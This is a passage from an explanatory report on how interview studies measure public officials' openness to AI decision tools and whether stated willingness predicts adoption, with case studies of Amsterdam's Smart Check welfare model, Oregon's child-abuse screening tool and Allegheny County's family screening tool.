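- The people being simulated should help choose the scenarios and outcomes before anyone builds the model, and should be able to challenge the results before they inform policy.
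- The official record should name who commissioned the simulation and who made each important choice. Someone independent should validate it, and people affected should have a way to contest its use.

One objection is that governments have long used simpler simulations in transport, public health and economics. Policymakers who reject a new one must still make assumptions about how people will behave, and their own guesses may be worse and harder to examine. One of the Australian officials similarly said that people "talk about the risks of the new, but not about the default". Luo and colleagues could reply that a model's output looks more authoritative than a guess, so people may be less likely to challenge it.

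The first precondition could also harm the groups it is meant to protect. If developers cannot validate a simulation for a marginalised group, Luo and colleagues would have them leave that group out and say so prominently. A city planning an evacuation might then test its routes on everyone except disabled residents and, despite the warning, know less about whether those residents could get out.

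Voluntary rules would also do little to prevent deliberate misuse. Well-meaning agencies would spend time and money complying, but a government that wanted to use a simulation against immigrants could ignore the rules. Legal requirements might work better, particularly for the third precondition, because a record of who made each choice would give affected people something to challenge in court.

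Luo and colleagues expect policymakers to adopt these simulations slowly, partly because elected officials fear blame for a faulty model. That seems plausible, since European public managers already report less AI in policy decisions than in their other work. Luo and colleagues see slow adoption as a chance to set rules before bad habits form, but it also leaves little experience to show which rules justify the burden they impose. Public participation, the second precondition, is the hardest to justify for early experiments, because it would be required even in a small test that no policymaker intended to act on.

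## How do interview studies measure openness, and what can they show?

Most of the evidence on why policymakers welcome or resist AI decision tools comes from semi-structured interviews, in which the interviewer has a fixed list of topics and questions but can follow up on answers freely. These interviews are good at bringing out officials' reasons, but much worse at showing how many officials share those reasons or whether a presentation of a tool changed anyone's mind.

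Methods vary a lot between studies. Johnston and colleagues asked Los Angeles policymakers about a proposed housing-matching tool, Kawakami and colleagues asked agency staff about past decisions on AI, and Yu and Talwalkar asked people in four fields why they use or avoid AI.

| | Johnston and colleagues | Kawakami and colleagues | Yu and Talwalkar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 13 policymakers | 16 staff of three agencies | 16 people, four from the public sector |
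| Route to them | One contact at the homelessness agency | Emails to leaders, who introduced colleagues | Collaborators, published authors, then referrals |
| Response | Not reported | 4 of 19 agencies replied, 3 took part | 4 of 13 public-sector contacts |
| Length | 60 to 75 minutes | 90 minutes | 45 to 60 minutes |
| Tool shown | Slides about one matching tool | None, but a design exercise | None |
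| Overall judgement of AI | Same question before and after the slides | None reported | None reported |
| Coding | Three joint rounds, then one researcher alone | 506 codes grouped into 52, 17 and finally 3 themes | Open coding, developed into four factors |

### Choosing and reaching officials

Researchers rarely have a full list of the people who influence a public service, so they usually start with someone who can introduce them to those people. In Los Angeles, Johnston and colleagues invited only English-speaking adults from two groups, whose names they withheld to protect participants. They do not report how many people declined.

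An introduction from a trusted colleague makes an official more likely to agree to an interview and perhaps to speak frankly. But the colleague may suggest people who are articulate, cooperative or already interested in AI. Some of those people may then decline, which can distort the sample further.

Suppose that half of a region's 100 policymakers are open to AI and half are against it. If 40 per cent of the supporters and 10 per cent of the opponents agree to an interview, the researchers will speak to 20 supporters and five opponents. The sample will be 80 per cent in favour, although the region is evenly divided. Interviewing twice as many people in the same way would not help, because a sample of 40 supporters and ten opponents would still be 80 per cent in favour.

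Nobody knows how strong this effect was in the studies, and its direction isn't always clear. Yu and Talwalkar looked only for people with experience of AI, and 16 of the 58 they contacted replied. The Los Angeles information sheet stated that the study would gauge policymakers' openness to AI, which could have put off opponents or attracted people keen to object. Participants received a $100 gift card if their employer allowed it, which may have brought in some people who didn't care much about AI.

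### Writing the guide

Kawakami and colleagues started their interviews with questions about decisions that an agency had already made, such as why it had introduced a tool and how it had tested it. This is a good way to interview officials, who may be used to presenting their organisation's position. They can repeat that position when asked for an opinion of AI, but it is harder to do so when describing who objected to a particular tool and what happened next. Colleagues or documents may also be able to confirm their account.

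The Los Angeles policymakers had no such decision to describe. Their interview guide had 20 questions. The first five were about their background and how the existing system worked, and the next three were about AI.

- Question 6 introduced AI through familiar examples, including Netflix recommendations and Google Maps, and asked what participants had heard about it in the news.
- Question 7 asked whether they had ever thought about how AI could use the client database to "make improved housing decisions", and whether the idea appealed to them or gave them hesitations.
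- Question 8 asked for the first overall judgement (positive, negative or a mix) and the reasons for it.

Question 8 is balanced, but question 7 assumes that AI would improve decisions. Participants therefore gave their first overall judgement after a question that slightly favoured AI. This might have made the later rise look smaller, because participants who had already become more positive had less room to become even more so.

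Yu and Talwalkar let participants choose which uses of AI to discuss. Participants raised 34 uses, including some that the researchers might not have thought to ask about. But this made the answers hard to compare, since only two of the 34 came up in as many as three of the four fields. If one official praises a drafting assistant and another criticises a risk score, they may not disagree, because they are judging different tools.

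### Showing a tool

Showing everyone the same tool avoids that problem. In Los Angeles, participants first saw slides about the shortcomings of the existing system, including racial gaps in who received housing and who left homelessness. They then saw the tool's projected benefits and its proposed queue. The slide text did not cover how the tool might fail.

Johnston, an AI specialist, conducted the interviews and answered participants' questions about what AI could do, but the researchers did not always correct misconceptions. This restraint is defensible because an interviewer who corrects every mistake may teach participants what to think. But some participants may then have judged a tool that nobody was proposing. For example, several doubted that AI could replace the whole housing process, though this was not necessarily the plan.

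Participants may also have wanted to please the interviewer. Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2012), in *"Yours is better!" Participant Response Bias in HCI*, measured this bias in 450 interviews in Bangalore, India. Respondents were about 2.5 times more likely to prefer a technology if they believed the interviewer had developed it, even when the alternative was identical. When the interviewer was a foreign researcher who needed a translator, they were five times more likely to prefer it. Respondents preferred the interviewer's version even when it was obviously worse.

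The pressure was probably weaker in Los Angeles, where the policymakers were experienced professionals with more influence over housing policy than their interviewer. Still, they had reasons to be polite. The information sheet stated that the interviews were for Johnston's dissertation and that Johnston was on the team revising the region's housing questionnaire. Two of the study's other researchers had helped design the matching tool.

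People may also favor a tool simply because it is new. Ma, Hiniker and Wobbrock set out to measure this bias in *Quantifying the Novelty Bias when Evaluating Interactive Prototypes* by asking 48 people to compare pairs of products that worked identically, including two AI chatbots. In Los Angeles, participants compared a new tool shown on slides with a system whose failings they knew from experience.

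The researchers took some steps to limit these pressures. They offered a negative answer and a mixed one, asked people to explain their choice, and let them say that a feature was no improvement. Before asking for the final judgement, Johnston asked each participant to name their greatest concern about AI and then its greatest potential benefit. One question also included a warning about choosing the wrong goal. If the system gave priority to people most likely to die on the street, it would probably favour White clients, because doctors are less likely to diagnose illnesses in other groups.

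Johnston and colleagues also published the questions, the slides and each participant's answers, so readers can look for bias. But they did not use an interviewer independent of the tool or a comparison group that saw no slides.

### The same question, asked twice

Question 20 repeated question 8 almost word for word. Five participants gave a more positive answer the second time, none gave a more negative one, and eight did not change.

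A sign test estimates how surprising this is. It ignores the eight people who did not change and supposes that each of the other five was equally likely to move up or down. The probability that all five would move up is (1/2)⁵, or 1 in 32. It is just as likely that all five would move down, so the probability of a result this one-sided in either direction is

2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625.

This is just above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. With only the four rises that Johnston and colleagues mention in their text, the probability would be 0.125.

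The count of five rises may be too high. The question offered three answers, and the researchers added "leaning positive" when someone with mixed feelings indicated it. Two of the five rises involved such a leaning, so they depend on how participants expressed themselves and how the researchers interpreted it. Only three participants moved from one of the offered answers to another, all upward. If rises and falls were equally likely, the probability of all three changes going in the same direction would be 0.25.

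This does not show that the slides had no effect. With only five changes, the test could not have produced a significant result, even when all five go in the same direction. Six rises and no falls would have given a p-value of 0.031.

A significant result would not have shown the cause, either. Participants may have learned something useful about the tool, warmed to the interviewer, or become more comfortable with AI after talking about it for an hour. To separate these explanations, researchers could randomly choose half the participants to see the slides and have the others spend the same time discussing the existing system. With 13 people, only an extreme difference would be statistically significant, such as openness rising in five of the seven people who saw the slides and none of the six who did not.

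### From transcripts to themes

The Los Angeles interviews produced 14 hours of recordings, and those by Kawakami and colleagues produced 16. To analyze such interviews, researchers usually use thematic analysis, in which they label passages of the transcripts with codes and group the codes into themes. For example, one frontline worker complained that using a tool takes much more than pushing a button. A coder might label this "hidden data entry", group it with other complaints about workload, and place that group under the theme of relations within the agency.

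Some codes come from the researchers' questions and others from what participants bring up. In the Los Angeles study, "Perceptions of AI" came from the questions and "Other AI Solutions" came from the participants. The interview guide had no question about other uses of AI, but participants suggested several, such as helping caseworkers check which housing a client was eligible for. A questionnaire with fixed answers would have missed these ideas.

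In the Los Angeles study, an AI specialist and a social work specialist each coded some of the transcripts, discussed their differences and agreed on a list of codes. They reached consensus after three rounds, and the AI specialist, who had also conducted the interviews, then coded the remaining transcripts alone. Because two people can read the same passage differently, involving the social work specialist was a useful safeguard, but it did not extend to every transcript.

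Some researchers measure how often coders agree, for example with Cohen's kappa, but others choose not to. In *Understanding Frontline Workers' and Unhoused Individuals' Perspectives on AI*, Kuo, Jones and colleagues (2023) interviewed 21 people about a tool that a US county uses to prioritise homeless people for housing. At least two researchers coded each transcript, producing 1,023 codes in all. The team did not calculate agreement because they used reflexive thematic analysis, an approach associated with Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke. In this approach, coders' different perspectives help to shape the themes, and discussing disagreements is part of the analysis.

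This is a good reason not to calculate agreement if the aim is to understand what people mean, but it is less convincing when researchers also count people. The count of ten out of 13 policymakers who wanted humans to stay involved depends on what the coder treats as wanting this. One participant may insist that a person approve every match, while another says only that it would be a shame to lose the human side of the work. If a second coder counted only the first kind of remark, the total might be much lower. A study that reports such counts should therefore have a second person count independently.

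### Reporting what officials said

Officials may speak more freely if nobody can identify them, but anonymity makes their statements harder to assess. Kawakami and colleagues do not reveal which of the three agencies a speaker worked for or what exact job the speaker held. Readers therefore cannot always tell whether two similar complaints come from two agencies or from people in the same office.

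Numbering participants helps because it shows when one person supplies a lot of the evidence. In the same study, all the numbered quotations about private suppliers and federal guidance come from a single agency leader. This leader's account may be accurate, but it does not show that several officials expressed the same view independently. Kuo and colleagues also checked their interpretations of the quotations with participants.

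### How far 13 answers can stretch

One of the 13 Los Angeles policymakers (8 per cent) thought AI matching would be mostly negative. The share among all such policymakers could be very different, even if the researchers had chosen the 13 at random from a large group.

The usual way to express this uncertainty is a 95 per cent confidence interval. At the upper end, suppose that a share p of all policymakers were opposed. The probability of finding no more than one opponent in 13 interviews would be

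(1 − p)¹³ + 13p(1 − p)¹².

If p is the share of policymakers who are opposed, the probability of finding at most one opponent in 13 interviews falls to 2.5 per cent when p is about 36 per cent. A larger share would make the actual result very surprising. At the lower end, the probability of finding at least one opponent is 1 − (1 − p)¹³, which is 2.5 per cent when p is about 0.2 per cent. The interval therefore runs from 0.2 to 36 per cent, so opposition could be almost non-existent or shared by more than a third of policymakers.

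The calculation assumes that the 13 came from a large group, but only a few dozen people may have this much influence over housing in Los Angeles. If there were only 26 and the 13 were chosen at random, finding one opponent among them would suggest that between one and seven of the 26 were opponents, or 4 to 27 per cent. Interviewing most of a small group can therefore be quite informative.

The 13 participants were not a random sample, so the true share could lie outside either interval if opponents were less likely to be invited or to accept. Correcting for this would require information about the people who did not take part.

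### Looking for reasons instead of proportions

Researchers who do these studies could reply that they want to learn what reasons officials have, not estimate proportions. A good reason is worth knowing about even if only one person gives it. For instance, one Los Angeles policymaker pointed out that the client database may not record which disability a person has. Researchers can check this in the database, and it matters for the tool no matter how many policymakers have noticed it.

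This is a strong reply, but a small sample can still miss important reasons. If a share p of officials have a particular reason, the probability that none of n randomly chosen officials has it is (1 − p)ⁿ. The table applies this formula to the three studies' sample sizes, counting only the four public-sector participants in Yu and Talwalkar's study.

| Share of officials with the reason | Missed by 4 interviews | Missed by 13 | Missed by 16 |
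|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 24% | 1% | Under 1% |
| 20% | 41% | 5% | 3% |
| 10% | 66% | 25% | 19% |
| 5% | 81% | 51% | 44% |

With thirteen interviews, a researcher is likely to hear a reason shared by a fifth of officials, but has only about an even chance of hearing one shared by a twentieth. A rare reason can still be decisive if a director with a veto holds it.

The figures are optimistic because they assume that participants mention every reason they have, when some may forget a reason or decide not to reveal it. Colleagues also tend to face similar circumstances, so 16 people from three agencies will probably give a narrower range of reasons than 16 people from 16 agencies.

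Many researchers look for saturation, the point at which further interviews stop producing new themes. Wood, Frings and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence machine learning-driven outpatient appointment management*, studied a tool that predicts which patients will miss hospital appointments in England's National Health Service (NHS). They reached saturation after interviewing 12 patients, but not after interviewing seven staff. Varied groups usually need more interviews, and the staff included a clinician, clinic managers, administrators and someone who phoned patients, while the patients had all received reminders from the same system.

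Saturation also applies only to the kind of people in the sample. If everyone who agrees to an interview likes AI, researchers may stop hearing new reasons after ten conversations without hearing the opponents' main objection. A small sample is most likely to be enough when the question is narrow, the participants have similar jobs, and the researchers have looked for people who disagree. Johnston and colleagues asked a fairly narrow question of a specialised group, but they do not report checking for saturation.

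### Breaking openness into parts

The Los Angeles question required a single judgement of whether AI would do good or harm. The theoretical framework of acceptability, which researchers developed to evaluate healthcare, splits this kind of judgement into seven parts. The table shows how an interviewer might ask a policymaker about each part for a housing-matching tool.

| Part | Possible question |
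|---|---|
| Affective attitude | How do you feel about the tool? |
| Burden | How much work would it create for your staff? |
| Ethicality | Does it fit your idea of a fair service? |
| Coherence | Can you explain how it chooses a home for someone? |
| Opportunity costs | What would you have to give up to pay for it? |
| Perceived effectiveness | Would it help more people leave homelessness? |
| Self-efficacy | Could your staff use it properly? |

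A policymaker might think the tool is fair and effective but that staff could not keep the records it needs. Someone else might expect it to work smoothly but find it unfair. Both would probably answer "a mix" to the single question. If the agency hired data-entry staff, the first person might change their mind, but the second would not.

Wood and colleagues drew on this framework and another on patients' attitudes to AI in healthcare when writing their questions. They introduced themselves to participants as independent evaluators with no link to the technology, which should have reduced the pressure to be polite. However, the tool's project manager at the hospital had invited the staff, and the seven who took part included a project manager for the technology.

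Separating the topics was more useful than an overall verdict would have been. Five of the seven staff had no concerns about AI in general, but six doubted that departments would keep using this tool. They had also found practical problems that would be hard to foresee from slides. The tool's display did not show appointment locations, so callers had to look them up in another system. Some patients who had never missed an appointment seemed offended by the call.

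Even a thorough study of acceptability cannot show whether a tool works. The wider evaluation found the system mostly acceptable to patients, but could not detect any reduction in missed appointments.

### Asking for ideas before revealing the design

People who see a finished design may comment on its details without questioning its purpose. Kuo and colleagues avoided this by adapting comicboarding, a method that uses unfinished comic strips to prompt ideas. They made eight strips about the county's housing tool, one for each stage of building and using it, from defining the problem to collecting feedback. Each strip took the participant through the same steps.

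1. The first panels introduced a character and a choice that the developers had to make.
2. A blank panel asked what the participant would do.
3. The researcher shared a few anonymous comments from earlier participants for discussion.
4. The last panel revealed what the developers had actually chosen, and the participant compared it with their own idea.

One choice was how to measure the harm that homelessness might do to someone. The county's tool predicts frequent emergency room visits, a Medicaid-funded stay in a psychiatric hospital, and a jail booking over the next 12 months. When participants learned this, some objected that these outcomes seemed to measure costs to public institutions more than suffering. They needed no knowledge of programming to make this criticism, though some county workers had doubted that people without technical knowledge could give useful feedback on the tool.

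The method could work well with policymakers too. In Los Angeles, an interviewer could have asked policymakers what should count as a successful match before telling them that the tool counts a match as successful if the person has no recorded return to homelessness within two years. Their answers would have shown whether they would have chosen the same goal.

Comicboarding sessions were long, however, averaging 108 minutes. The researchers also chose which comments from other people to share, and these could influence a participant as much as a favourable slide. The 21 participants were county workers, staff of non-profit services, and people who were or had been homeless, so the study does not show how senior officials would react to the comics. Four county workers received their invitation from their own supervisor. The researchers told participants that the research team was independent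 of the county, but some of these workers may still have been careful about what they said.

### Showing failures

In *AI Failure Cards*, Tang, Zhi and colleagues (2024) studied the same county tool, starting with its failures. They held workshops with people who had been homeless, frontline workers and local policy advocates. Two service providers who helped design the method collected 45 accounts of how the tool had harmed people, and the researchers grouped these by cause.

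Participants used three sets of cards. The first explained how the tool worked, the second used comics to illustrate common failures, and the third suggested possible responses. One failure card showed how the outcome a tool predicts may be a poor substitute for the one people care about. Participants said the cards helped them understand why the failures had happened. The project has since grown into a set of free methods that other organisations can adapt, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CommunityAI*.

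The cards would measure openness poorly on their own, because showing people only failures could bias them against a tool, just as showing them only benefits could bias them in its favour. They would be more useful alongside the Los Angeles slides. An interviewer could show half the policymakers the benefits first and the other half the failures first, and ask for a judgement after each set. If their judgements depended heavily on which set they had seen last, that would suggest they did not yet have a settled view.

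### Interviewing people again after a pilot

Participants in Los Angeles gave their second answer at most 75 minutes after the interview began. Asking them again a few weeks later would show whether the more positive answers lasted. The team had told participants in the information sheet that it might contact them about future studies, so a follow-up would not have been hard to arrange.

Interviewing officials before and after a pilot would be even more informative. Wood and colleagues interviewed staff only once, after they had used the tool, so the study could not measure how anyone's opinion had changed. Participants in all four fields told Yu and Talwalkar that opinions of AI had improved as people got used to it, but people's memories of their past opinions are unreliable.

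Researchers would still need a comparison group, because AI and its reputation can change a lot during a year-long pilot. They could interview similar officials in an area without the tool at the same two points. They would also have to track people who left, since those who disliked the tool most might leave first.

In the first interview, interviewers could ask each official what result would persuade them that the tool was worth keeping. One of the hospital staff thought that missed appointments would have to fall by at least 10 per cent. If the tool later meets an official's target and the official still opposes it, their main objection is probably about something else, and the interviewer can ask what it is.

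## Does stated willingness predict what agencies do?

Stated willingness seems to be a poor predictor of what agencies do. Officials in Amsterdam and Oregon wanted AI decision tools enough to build them, but later gave them up. Allegheny County has kept a similar tool for a decade despite much the same criticism. Even when an agency keeps a tool, its staff may ignore it.

### Why intention and action come apart

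Officials can tell an interviewer that a tool sounds promising without committing to anything. To adopt it, they would have to find money and staff, and answer for the tool if it went wrong. Criticizing a tool in an interview doesn't commit them to rejecting it either, so officials who object to a tool might still accept it when short of staff.

Adoption also needs several people to agree. Suppose a tool needs approval from a director, a finance officer, a lawyer, an IT manager and an elected council, and each is 80 per cent likely to agree. If they decide independently, the chance that all five agree is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. About two-thirds of such proposals would therefore fail, even though interviewers would find 80 per cent support. Colleagues influence one another, so the real chance of approval is probably higher, but it cannot exceed 80 per cent.

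People also change jobs, and a new director can end a project the last one wanted. A pilot can change minds too. Someone who agrees to a pilot has agreed to find out whether a tool works, so rejecting it afterwards isn't inconsistent.

Among European managers, 63 per cent reported planned AI projects and 52 per cent reported projects in use, but nobody has checked how many of those plans went ahead.

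### What Amsterdam wanted, and who objected

In Amsterdam, caseworkers can pass suspicious welfare applications to investigators, who may demand bank records or visit the applicant's home unannounced. Investigators find nothing wrong in more than half of these cases. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a predictive tool to take over the first screening. The fullest account is the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw.

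Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser and former fraud investigator, wanted the city to check only people who needed checking. The city expected to save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection. Officials also knew that the Dutch government had resigned in 2021 after authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of child benefit fraud, partly because of an algorithm.

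They therefore chose a type of model whose predictions people can trace. The model used 15 facts about an applicant, such as assets and previous benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. According to the City of Amsterdam's *Researchworthiness*, an entry in the Dutch register of government algorithms, one employee would check whether a flagged application deserved investigation, a second would investigate and a third would decide.

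The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the project. But in March 2022 the Participation Council, an advisory group of up to 15 benefit recipients and advocates, called for the city to stop, arguing that only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent and that processing everyone's data to find them was disproportionate. The developers removed age and some other variables in response, but continued the project.

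Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, objected that correcting Smart Check's bias against migrants in general could still leave the tool unfair to migrant women. The elected city council heard about the pilot only in March 2023, the month officials had planned to start it. At that stage, the critics who knew most about the tool had no power to stop it.

### How the city measured fairness

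Amsterdam wanted the burden of needless investigations to fall equally on different groups, so it compared the share of all applicants in each group whom the tool wrongly flagged. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the results for the first version of the model, which the city tested on recent applications without consequences for the applicants.

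| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |

Multiplying the first two rows gives the third. By the city's measure, the model was biased against non-Dutch applicants, who were about 30 per cent more likely to be wrongly flagged. But flags on Dutch applicants were more often wrong, so someone who cared most about the second row could call the same model biased against Dutch applicants. If the groups differ in the share of applications that need investigating, reducing one gap tends to widen another.

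The developers then changed how much each past case counted in training. They gave less weight to non-Western applicants whose files had deserved investigation and more weight to those whose files had not. They did the opposite for Western applicants. This almost closed the gap between the two groups on the city's measure. Internal tests also suggested that the model was 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers.

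The city had meanwhile tested its caseworkers for bias, which agencies rarely do, and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

### What the pilot showed

In the spring and summer of 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through Smart Check. Lighthouse Reports found that the tool led to more investigations and that its flags were right about as often as the caseworkers' had been. The bias had also reversed, with women 22 per cent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals more likely than others.

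The city's project summary on openresearch.amsterdam is more favourable. It reports that the tool appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, and that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The two accounts conflict, because a tool that flags more people and is right equally often must wrongly flag more of them. They may rest on different comparisons. Lighthouse Reports published its data and gives more detail, but it relied on totals from the city, which could not reproduce all of its earlier results.

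The city had good reason to call the bias analysis inconclusive. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the tool wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the men, it would have wrongly flagged 80 men. A rate 22 per cent higher for women would mean about 98 women. Even if the tool treated both sexes alike, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in six.

The extra investigations are easier to explain, because more than half of the training files had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7 per cent of ordinary applicants. A hypothetical model might flag 80 per cent of the files that deserve investigation and 20 per cent of those that don't.

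| | Training files | Ordinary applications |
|---|---|---|
| Deserve investigation | 500 | 70 |
| Do not | 500 | 930 |
| Correct flags | 400 | 56 |
| Wrong flags | 100 | 186 |

The model is right four times out of five on the training files. On ordinary applications, it flags 242 people and is wrong about more than three-quarters of them. Lighthouse Reports thinks a higher threshold for flagging could easily have solved this problem but finds the reversed bias harder to explain.

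It's also unclear what the city could compare the pilot with. The joint investigation describes a person reviewing each application alongside the model, but Lighthouse's technical analysis states that the model replaced the caseworkers' screening. If it did, the city had no human decisions from the same months to compare with the model's.

### Why the city stopped

The project team wanted about 12 more months to improve the model. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, ended the project instead. He later told the city council that a pilot that showed enormous bias would have been "very difficult to justify", and that other parties would rightly have criticised the decision to run it. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* also describes mounting political pressure. The council accepted his decision in April 2024. The city estimated that the project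 had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

Less than two months before the alderman's announcement, the city's executive defended algorithms in general in a letter to the local audit office, *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (City of Amsterdam, 2023). It called a ban undesirable and unnecessary, and argued that well-designed algorithms could be more objective than staff. An interviewer that October would have found the executive open to algorithms and might well have expected Smart Check to continue.

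The standard for success also seems to have risen. One goal of the pilot was to decrease bias relative to the city's caseworkers, but the city said it stopped because it could not rule out discrimination with certainty. Its caseworkers could not have met that standard either, yet the city went back to relying on them. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, found this the difficult part of the decision.

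Stopping was still defensible. In early November de Zwart had advised the city that the tool risked automating unequal treatment, and that nobody had shown it was useful enough to justify that risk. The pilot did little to show that it was. Bodaar, who had wanted a fairer system, now thinks the city may have been wrong to start with such a complicated one, and says the city will not use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again.

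### Oregon's screening tool

Officials in Oregon began with a workload problem. In 2018 call screeners sent about 44,000 of 85,974 reports of child abuse or neglect (51 per cent) for investigation, up from about 29,000 of 67,466 (43 per cent) in 2012. In a 2019 report, Oregon DHS, the state's human services department, also suggested that screeners were struggling to pick out the most serious cases. Authorities removed a child from home within two years in 13 per cent of the cases screeners sent for investigation and in 8 per cent of those they did not.

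The department introduced its Safety at Screening Tool in 2018, modelled on Allegheny County's. The tool gave each child two scores from 1 to 4. One estimated the chance of removal from home if staff investigated, and the other estimated the chance of a later investigation if they did not.

As designed, this tool met many of the conditions officials raise in interviews. Screeners did not have to enter extra data and were free to disagree with the scores. Field staff, supervisors and lawyers had advised on its development. The department also set separate cut-offs for different racial and ethnic groups to make the tool's error rates more similar across them.

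In May 2022 the Oregon Department of Human Services told staff that it would stop using its AI tool for child abuse cases by the end of June. *Oregon dropping AI tool used to help decide child abuse cases* (Ho and Burke, 2022) reports that an email to staff presented the change as a way to reduce disparities in which families the state investigates. But in Willamette Week's *Oregon Department of Human Services to End Its Use of Child Abuse* (2022), spokesman Jake Sunderland said that the scores did not fit the department's new screening process and that biased results were not the cause.

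That process, Structured Decision Making, is less automated, and many other child welfare agencies use it. It relies on information about the particular family, and Sunderland said the department could not incorporate a score based on aggregate data.

The timing made people suspect another cause. In April the Associated Press had reported research suggesting that Allegheny's tool would have recommended investigating two-thirds of Black children, compared with about half of other children. Ron Wyden, a US senator for Oregon, then asked the department about racial bias, and later welcomed the withdrawal as a response to those concerns. Sunderland denied any link with the press coverage.

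The department says it decided to replace its screening process in 2021, which supports Sunderland's account. But the tool's incompatibility with the new process explains why the department couldn't keep the tool, not why officials preferred the new process to the old one. Sunderland declined to give more detail. The department was also about to hire its eighth child welfare director in six years, so some of the tool's original supporters may have left, though no one has shown that this affected the decision.

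Oregon had also piloted a tool to help decide when foster children could go home, but paused the pilot because the data were inadequate. It had considered three more tools and built none of them. In all, officials had been interested enough to consider at least five tools, but none was in use by July 2022.

### Allegheny County's tool

Allegheny County still says on its website that the family screening tool it introduced in 2016 helps call screeners. The tool covers only reports of possible neglect and similar problems, because the law requires staff to investigate every allegation of physical or sexual abuse (Pittsburgh Post-Gazette, 2017).

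Allegheny County began commissioning evaluations of its child welfare screening tool in 2015, before the tool was in use. One firm studied how the tool changed screeners' work, and a separate evaluation measured its effects. In 2019 the county's Department of Human Services reported that the tool had not increased the share of children whom staff investigated, but had changed which children they investigated, and that more of those children turned out to need help.

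MuckRock's *Faced with spikes in child abuse reports, one Pennsylvania county turns to* quotes the evaluation's finding that accuracy rose for children whom staff investigated but may have fallen slightly for those they did not. The county had decided against a randomised trial, mainly for practical reasons, so other changes during those years could explain some of the difference. It introduced a revised version of the tool in December 2018, partly because of the evaluation's findings.

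A more recent paper by Rittenhouse and colleagues, accepted in May 2026, found that the tool reduced disparities between Black and White children, both in decisions to investigate and in removals from home. This does not necessarily contradict the research that the Associated Press reported, because that research estimated what the tool would have recommended by itself, while Rittenhouse and colleagues measured what happened once staff could see the tool's scores and overrule them.

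The county kept the tool in 2022, so a paper from 2026 cannot explain that decision. Its leaders answered the criticism in public, as they had in 2018 when Virginia Eubanks criticised the tool in a book. Erin Dalton, the department's director, said that workers should not have to make some 15,000 such decisions a year "with incredibly imperfect information", according to NCJA's *Child Welfare and AI Debate Mirrors Criminal System’s Struggle*. Dalton had helped to pioneer the tool, so one of its strongest supporters was running the agency when it faced this criticism.

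Some objections remained. For example, the Pulitzer Center reported that families and their lawyers were not allowed to know the scores.

### How staff use a tool once they have it

When an agency keeps a tool, its staff may still use it in different ways or ignore it. Of 13 children's services practitioners interviewed at four sites in Britain and the United States, nine combined the tool's output with their own judgement, five ignored it and one followed it. Two of the 13 responded in more than one of these ways. The tools were an AI risk score, a short AI-generated brief about a child, and a dashboard that used fixed rules instead of AI.

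| Condition | Those who combined it with judgement | Those who ignored it |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Knew what data it used and what it predicted | Knew little about how it worked |
| View of human judgement | Saw its limits and biases | Thought it superior |
| Value | Expected to miss less | Saw little that it could add |
| Influence | Could suggest changes | Felt that nobody acted on complaints |
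| Fit with expectations | Mostly found that it agreed with them | Had seen scores that made no sense to them |

The chance to influence a tool seemed to matter even when the tool had obvious faults. Two practitioners used the same dashboard and knew that its data were out of date. One had gone to a school to discuss a child whom the dashboard flagged as high risk, and learned that the child had died. This person's complaints had no effect, and they stopped paying attention to the tool. The other joined a project to update the data and kept using the dashboard.

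The last condition in the table is a poor reason to rely on a tool, because a tool that always agrees with staff adds nothing. Seven of the nine who combined a tool with judgement still showed signs of bias, for instance by treating a low-risk case as dangerous because a similar case had gone wrong the week before.

Only one interviewee followed the tool, so the interviews could not show what leads people to do so. But this practitioner's answers give a reason for caution about stated intentions. The practitioner said that the number of warning flags would not guide their decision. The interviewer then described a child whom the practitioner knew and was not worried about, but to whom the tool had given five flags, and the practitioner said they would investigate immediately.

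General enthusiasm predicted behavior no better. Twelve of the 13 were optimistic about technology, but five of those 12 ignored the tool. Training did not explain the differences, because people with the same training understood the same tool very differently.

Five of the 13 were not actively using their tool when they gave these answers, so they were partly describing what they expected to do. The conditions could also result from use, since someone who consults a tool every day will learn more about how it works than someone who has decided to ignore it.

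### Stated conditions against deciding ones

Officials' most common condition is that a person make the final decision. Amsterdam, Oregon and Allegheny County all met this condition, so it cannot explain why only Allegheny kept its tool. It may be necessary for starting a project at all, since few officials would have agreed to any of the three tools without it.

Officials in all three places worried about bias in advance, and it contributed to the decision in Amsterdam and perhaps in Oregon. But technical corrections did not protect either tool. The outcome seems to have depended on whether a particular leader was prepared to defend the tool in public while the evidence was still uncertain, as Dalton was but Groot Wassink was not.

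Oregon's stated reason, a clash with a new screening process, is the kind officials are least likely to foresee. They can tell an interviewer that a tool must fit their current work, but they may not know how their agency will work four years later.

In Amsterdam, officials' stated conditions for stopping the project were still a better guide to what the city would do than their stated enthusiasm. The developers knew from early on that the city would cancel the project if they could not correct the bias. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, liked that the city would test whether the tool worked instead of continuing regardless.

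### Too few cases for a rate

Two of these three agencies gave up their tools, but that rate may not hold for agencies in general. Journalists and researchers write about tools that cause controversy, and reporters may never cover an unremarkable tool that has worked acceptably for years. In other well-known cases, Rotterdam suspended a welfare fraud model, and Illinois dropped a predictive child welfare tool (Ho and Burke, 2022, *An algorithm that screens for child neglect raises concerns*).

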